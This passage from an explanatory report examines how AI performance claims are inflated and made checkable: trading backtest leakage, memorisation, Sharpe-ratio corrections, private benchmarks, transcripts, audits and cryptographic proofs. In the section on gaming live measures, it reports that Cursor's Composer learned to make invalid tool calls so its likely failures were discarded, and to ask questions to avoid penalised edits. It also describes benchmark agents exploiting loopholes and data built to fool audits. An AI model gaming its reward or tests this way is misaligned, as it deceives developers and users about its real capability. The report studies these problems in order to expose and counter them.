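The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Even in the first trial, one participant held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, according to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*.

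Random assignment allows a fair comparison of the tasks in a trial, but it provides no information about tasks that developers never submit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) used deliberately optimistic assumptions about the missing tasks and developers, which raised the estimated speed-up from 6% to about 20%.

Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because they can bias the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the hardest of these, the finished tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Some developers also did other work while an AI agent was running, which made their times hard to measure.

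### Forecasts, trades and knowledge of the future

Forecasting and trading allow an unusually clean live test, because nobody can train a model on outcomes that haven't happened yet. But a live test can take months or years, so vendors often use a backtest, which runs the system on past events as if they were still in the future. A backtest is misleading if later information leaks into it.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much a small timing error can matter. A simple rule bought a stock for a day after good company news and bet against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to share prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, partly because it traded at the 4:00 p.m. close on news published later that evening. When Wang used publication times and traded from the next morning, the same rule lost 0.067% per trade.

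A model may also have memorized past outcomes. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no market data and asked whether individual stocks had risen or fallen during 20-day periods in 2022. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave the same model only a company's stock symbol and the dates of an earnings announcement. The model correctly predicted the direction of the share price for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. With 598 announcements in the main sample, the standard error of this difference is at least 4 percentage points, so the drop could be due to chance, and the stock-movement test is stronger evidence of memorization.

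Several apparent remedies are unreliable:

- *Instructions.* A tester can tell the model to ignore later events, but *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge comes from after a given date.
- *Training cutoffs.* *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites models that gave specific information about events after their stated cutoffs.
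- *Search filters.* *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-restricted search that returned an article on how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021, which were supposed to be still in the future.

The choice of questions can also leak information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a company that shuts down. News reports then mention it less often, so questions written from those reports will include fewer about the company's later results than a forecaster would have been asked at the time.

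AI traders have done poorly in tests with stronger protection against leaks. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a test on data from March to July 2025 in which most agents failed to beat buying and holding shares. Wang's first study found no statistically significant alpha, the return left after accounting for the general market and broad investment styles, in 91 runs of six models. The market and those styles explained 78% of the return in the median run, so an investor could have earned much of the same return without the agent.

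### How long does a trading record have to be?

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, show how to convert it into a t-statistic, the number of standard errors by which the average return exceeds zero:

t = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

An annual ratio of 2 would be excellent if it lasted. But over three months it gives t = 2 × √0.25 = 1, and a worthless strategy would do at least that well about 16% of the time. Reaching t = 2 would take one year at a ratio of 2 and four years at a ratio of 1. The formula assumes that returns in different periods are independent.

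Short records also make it hard to measure leakage. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents built on GPT-4o over six months before the model's training cutoff and six months after it. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second. By the formula above, a six-month Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so any one of these drops could be chance. The agents also shared a model and traded in the same periods, so their results aren't independent. The paper's direct test of memory is more convincing, because three models averaged 85% or more on each type of question about past prices and market events.

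A long record can still be misleading if it is the best of many. In Harvey and Liu's example, a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of 0.0008. If that strategy was the best of 200 independent strategies, the corrected p-value is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.15.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction that also allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. It starts with the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to achieve, which *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) writes as

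SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding value on a standard normal curve. The part in square brackets approximates m_k, the expected maximum used earlier to estimate the gain from publishing only the best result. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

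DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1)/√(1 − a × SR + (b − 1)/4 × SR²)]

where SR is the best strategy's ratio and T is the number of returns. The skewness, a, is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis, b, is higher if extreme returns are common. For a normal distribution, a is 0 and b is 3. SR and SR₀ must use the same period as the returns, such as a day.

Suppose a vendor tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of daily data. Their annual ratios will have a standard deviation of about 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. The part in square brackets is 2.24, so the best ratio will be about 0.45 × 2.24 ≈ 1.0. An article reprinted in *STATS 207 L18* (2020) gives 45 as the most versions anyone should try with five years of data.

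If the vendor's best strategy has an annual ratio of 1.5, the deflated ratio is about Φ[(1.5 − 1.0) × √5] = 0.87, below the usual requirement of 0.95, even though t is about 3.4, which looks like very strong evidence. This correction is stricter than the best-of-k calculation, which gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the same record. It is stricter because it allows for as much random error around SR₀ as a single strategy would have, although the best of 45 lucky results varies less.

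Both calculations require the number of strategies tried, which outsiders rarely know. Live trading doesn't solve this problem if the vendor runs many accounts and advertises only the most successful.

### When a system games the live measure

A model can also learn to game measures of real use, particularly if its developer trains it on them. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on such measures. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards for reinforcement learning and can release an improved version as often as every five hours.

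Composer found two ways to exploit this system. The first arose because Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those outcomes would be missing from the data and wouldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid requests as failures.

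Composer also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes appropriate, but the reward never discouraged asking too much. Without a correction, the share of responses in which it edited code would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring that share, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they need. That helps only if the measure reflects their dissatisfaction. Cursor, for example, measures improvement partly by how often an agent's edits remain in the user's code. Suppose an agent makes one edit for each request it attempts, and that 95% of its edits last on 700 easy requests and 50% on 300 hard ones. If it attempts them all, 815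 of its 1,000 edits (about 82%) will last. If it asks questions instead of attempting 200 of the hard ones, the rate rises to 89%, but only 715 edits last. A buyer who sees only the percentage would think the agent had improved.

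## What arrangements make a performance claim checkable?

A buyer who sees only a percentage can't detect most of the gaming described so far. Vendors, benchmark organisers and regulators can arrange for outsiders to see more, but each arrangement blocks only some kinds of gaming.

| Arrangement | What it blocks | What it misses | Main cost | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, rotating questions | Training on the questions | Practising the format | Writing new questions | The test's custodian |
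| Registered plan, all runs disclosed | Hidden selection | Contamination | Publishing bad results | Whoever counts the runs |
| Mandatory transcripts | Most cheated passes | Help that never appears in the log | Reviewing long logs | The reviewer |
| Outside auditor | False reports, flattering settings | Gaming built into the model | Fees and early access | The auditor and its funders |
| Cryptographic proof | Invented scores, swapped models | Contamination, hidden selection | Enormous computing power | Almost nobody |
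| Secure hardware | Invented scores, swapped models | Contamination, hidden selection | Special equipment | The chip maker |

### Private tests and their custodians

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions and answers secret while publishing what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their closest precedents are the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and NIST's tests of face recognition software. NIST runs every vendor's software on the same hidden images, often keeps the images secret afterwards, and publishes detailed results.

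Test questions are harder to keep secret from the vendor of a commercial language model than from students, who remember only a few questions after an exam. The tester usually has to send the questions to the vendor's computers, where the vendor can log them all, work out the answers and train its next model on them.

Replacing some of the tasks each round limits how much training on logged tasks can inflate a score. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of a private test's 400 tasks, and that after training on the logged tasks it solves 90% of those. If the custodian replaces a quarter of the tasks, the agent's next score will be 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 = 82.5%. That is still badly inflated, but the custodian can now compare the agent's scores on the 300 old tasks and the 100 new ones. The 30-point gap is almost six standard errors, so chance can't explain it, but the custodian still has to check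 that the new tasks aren't harder.

The organization that keeps a test private may have a conflict of interest. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues warn that the data it sells could resemble its tests, which would give its customers an advantage even if no test questions leaked.

FrontierMath had a more direct conflict of interest. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced o3, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise. If o3 had memorised the solutions, the released version would probably have scored well above the 10% that Epoch measured. But outsiders who read the December announcement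 did not know that they were relying on a verbal promise.

Epoch later said it would not give OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. Comparing a model's scores on those problems and the rest would detect only gross cheating. If a model scores around 25%, the difference between its scores on 50 problems and on 240 others has a standard error of 6.7 points, so a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance.

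Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. Researchers could audit SWE-bench Pro's broken tasks because those tasks were public, whereas only people with access to FrontierMath's problems could have found the errors in 42% of them. Wohnig and colleagues suggest a compromise in their proposal for a shared testing platform, PeerBench:

- The people who write the questions publish a hash of each question and answer before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.
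- Every model runs in the same sealed environment, which logs all inputs and outputs.
- After each round, the organisers retire a fixed share of the questions and may publish them. Anyone can then look for errors and use the hashes to check that nobody has altered the questions.

Vendors would pay for the computing, and the people who write and review questions would gain or lose reputation. This would spread trust over many people instead of one company, but someone would still have to pay for a steady supply of good questions.

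A benchmark can also use questions that nobody has answered, so there is no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses one such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of unsolved research problems. Such problems are scarce, however, and results on them provide little evidence of how well a model does routine work.

### Plans registered before the test

Even when a test is private, a vendor can try 27 variants and publish only the best. To rule that out, a tester can register a plan in advance that states which systems it will run, how many times, and what result would support the claim.

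*SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for cataloguing books, shows what a useful plan contains. It set out to show that it ranks models in much the same order as two collections of real library material, and it fixed the pass criteria before running three of the four versions of the task. A version passed if its rank correlation with each collection was at least 0.6, with an interval entirely above zero, and at least three versions had to pass. All four did, though the paper discloses that one of the four results was already known when the criteria were set.

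*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at a company, shows how to handle a departure from the plan. The researchers had planned to include a comparison with LMArena's rankings only if LMArena listed every model in the study. One model was missing, but they reported the comparison anyway and labelled it as an addition made after the fact.

A registered plan is weak evidence if the vendor could have run the test privately beforehand. A vendor can run a public benchmark on a hundred versions of its model, pick the best one and then register a plan to test that version. Registration therefore works best when a custodian holds the questions, because the custodian can count every run and publish all the scores.

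*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) analyses a way to remove the reward for entering many variants that doesn't require publishing every score. Each vendor ranks its own models, and the leaderboard then lowers scores where necessary so that no model scores higher than one its vendor ranked above it. Suppose a vendor enters two equally good models and ranks A above B. If A scores 1,050 and B scores 1,070 by luck, the leaderboard shows both at 1,050. The vendor's top score is always that of the model it ranked first, so entering more models doesn't give it more chances at a lucky high score.

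The rule depends on vendors ranking their own models honestly, and they have some reason not to. A vendor whose best chance of winning is on a separate leaderboard for open-weight models might rank its open model first, even if its closed model is better, so that an unlucky score for the closed model couldn't pull the open one down. The paper therefore also considers a version that overrides the vendor's ranking once there are enough votes to order the models confidently.

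### Transcripts and audit trails

Terminal-Bench tightened its rules in 2026 after finding entries that had, for example, hidden encrypted solutions in the agent's program or uploaded the test files along with the agent. The rules now require a transcript for every passing run. They also distinguish between two kinds of misconduct:

- If an agent exploits a loophole, such as finding the solution online, that run scores zero.
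- If the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks, the organisers remove the whole entry and decide whether the submitter may try again.

An AI judge reviews all passing runs, and submitters can challenge its findings. The organisers don't need to prove intent. One company said it had uploaded the test files by accident, and the organisers removed its entry but invited it to resubmit.

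These rules have gaps. A transcript may not show a solution stored inside the agent's program, and the organisers say they still rely on the community to help find cheating. They plan to publish the judge so that honest submitters can check their entries before submitting, but dishonest ones could use it to learn which kinds of cheating it misses. Since only passing runs need transcripts, readers can't tell how many complete attempts a submitter made before choosing one to enter.

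Transcripts also can't show whether the tasks themselves were sound. Ganhotra proposes a norm that would help with this: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any details that the tests require but the instructions don't mention
- what the organisers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
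- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for vendors' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no scores for rival models and did not explain what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. An audit trail would at least show readers what the 73.1% measured, but outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI to report the score accurately.

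### Outside auditors

An auditor could run such a test without publishing the questions. The vendor would give the auditor the model before release. The auditor would run it with both the vendor's harness and a standard one, then publish both scores whether or not the vendor liked them. Euro NCAP does something similar for cars and has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997.

Auditing large AI models is expensive, and the vendor often controls access to the model. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI had the right to approve the report. An auditor that depends on one vendor for money or access has a reason to avoid offending it. Funding from several vendors, governments and donors would reduce that pressure. The auditor must also confirm that it tested the same model customers receive, a problem that cryptographic proofs address.

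### Proving that a model produced a score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe how a vendor can prove a score without revealing the model's weights:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the model, such as a hash of its weights. The commitment doesn't reveal the weights, but the vendor can't later pass off different weights as the same model.
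2. The vendor runs the model on the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. The proof convinces a checker that the committed weights turn this question into this answer, and reveals nothing else about the weights.
3. Anyone can check the proofs, compare the answers with the answer key and calculate the score.
4. After the product goes on sale, a customer can challenge the vendor to prove that an answer came from the same weights.

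Customers can challenge a random sample of answers instead of every one. If a vendor secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, challenging 29 answers at random would have a 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95% chance of catching at least one from the cheaper model. The MMD test described earlier had almost no power to detect substitution even when 20% of the answers came from a substitute model.

A proof of this kind covers only the calculation that leads from the weights to the answers, so it cannot show that the test was unseen. If the model memorised the answers in training, they are stored in the weights, and the calculation is just as valid. The vendor could also test 27 models and prove only the best score.

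Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, constructed training data that made a model do well on a known test and badly elsewhere. The model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy but score below 30% on new data of the same kind. Also requiring a proof that the vendor had trained the model correctly would not have helped, because the deception was in the data. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, so the results don't show how large the effect would be for a language model.

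One remedy is for the vendor to commit to the model before the auditor draws new questions, so that the vendor can't tune the model to them. The vendor then proves its answers.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the number of questions. Suppose the vendor claims an error rate of at most *t*, and the auditor passes any model with a measured error rate of up to *t* + δ. With *n* questions, the chance of failing a model that meets the claim, or of passing one whose true error rate is above *t* + 2δ, is at most

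2e^(−2nδ²)

For a claimed success rate of 90%, *t* is 10%. With 10,000 questions and a δ of 2 points, the chance of either mistake is below 0.1%, and a pass shows that the true success rate is at least 86%. With only 500 questions, δ would have to be about 8.7 points for the same confidence, and a pass would show only that the true rate is at least about 73%. An exact calculation would give a somewhat better guarantee, but a short test still couldn't confirm the claim precisely. Each audit needs new questions because the vendor has seen the old ones.

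The main obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. South and colleagues demonstrated their system on small models and needed a separate proof for every token a language model generated. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that newer systems can prove a whole generated sequence at once, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a version of DeepSeek built to produce such proofs. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered these proofs, and reports that the overhead for leading models is orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable.

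Secure hardware is an alternative to cryptographic proofs that takes less computation. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting the computer's owner alter it, then issues a signed statement of what it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work that ran AI safety benchmarks this way, so that outsiders could confirm which model was tested and under what conditions. The protected program could include an agent's harness, which a proof about the model's weights alone would not cover. But outsiders have to trust the chip maker, and the signed statement reveals no more about the model's training data than a cryptographic proof does.

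### When a false claim has legal consequences

Regulators can demand evidence that a vendor would not publish voluntarily. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC also said that the company had trained the underlying model to classify academic writing, so the detector may have worked much better on that. The settlement, which the FTC made final in August 2025, imposed no fine, but it bars Workado from advertising the detector's accuracy unless the company has reliable evidence when it makes the claim.

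Under this standard, the FTC only has to show that the claim was misleading or that the company lacked the evidence for it, not that anyone meant to deceive customers.

Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate, which Pieces denied, and they settled without a fine in September 2024. Confirming such a low rate would require checking about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination, because when a tester finds no errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The result would also depend on what counts as "severe". For five years, the settlement requires Pieces either to explain what any advertised measure means and how it calculated the figure, or to have an independent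 auditor support the claim.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and vendors must state that level in the instructions for use. This gives regulators a specific claim to check, but they still need a sound test.

### Are rankings enough?

All these arrangements cost money, and Hardt suggests that buyers may not always need them. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that benchmarks contribute to science mainly through their rankings of models, not their scores. To test how far rankings carry over to other data, researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

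Some recent AI benchmarks produce stable rankings. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), about 94% of model pairs ranked in the same order on public and held-out tasks. *RehearsalBench* compared 12 models and correctly identified the better forecaster of real changes in 89% of pairs.

Hardt does not think this stability extends to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding a weak model to such a benchmark can change the order of the leaders. Rankings also vary between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.52, which means that two benchmarks typically ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After the researchers gave every model the same practice for each test, τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs. About half of the disagreement therefore seems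 to come from unequal preparation.

Rankings are least reliable among the leaders, where vendors compete hardest. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differed by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. A buyer can use this ranking to rule out agents far down the list, but not to choose between the top two.
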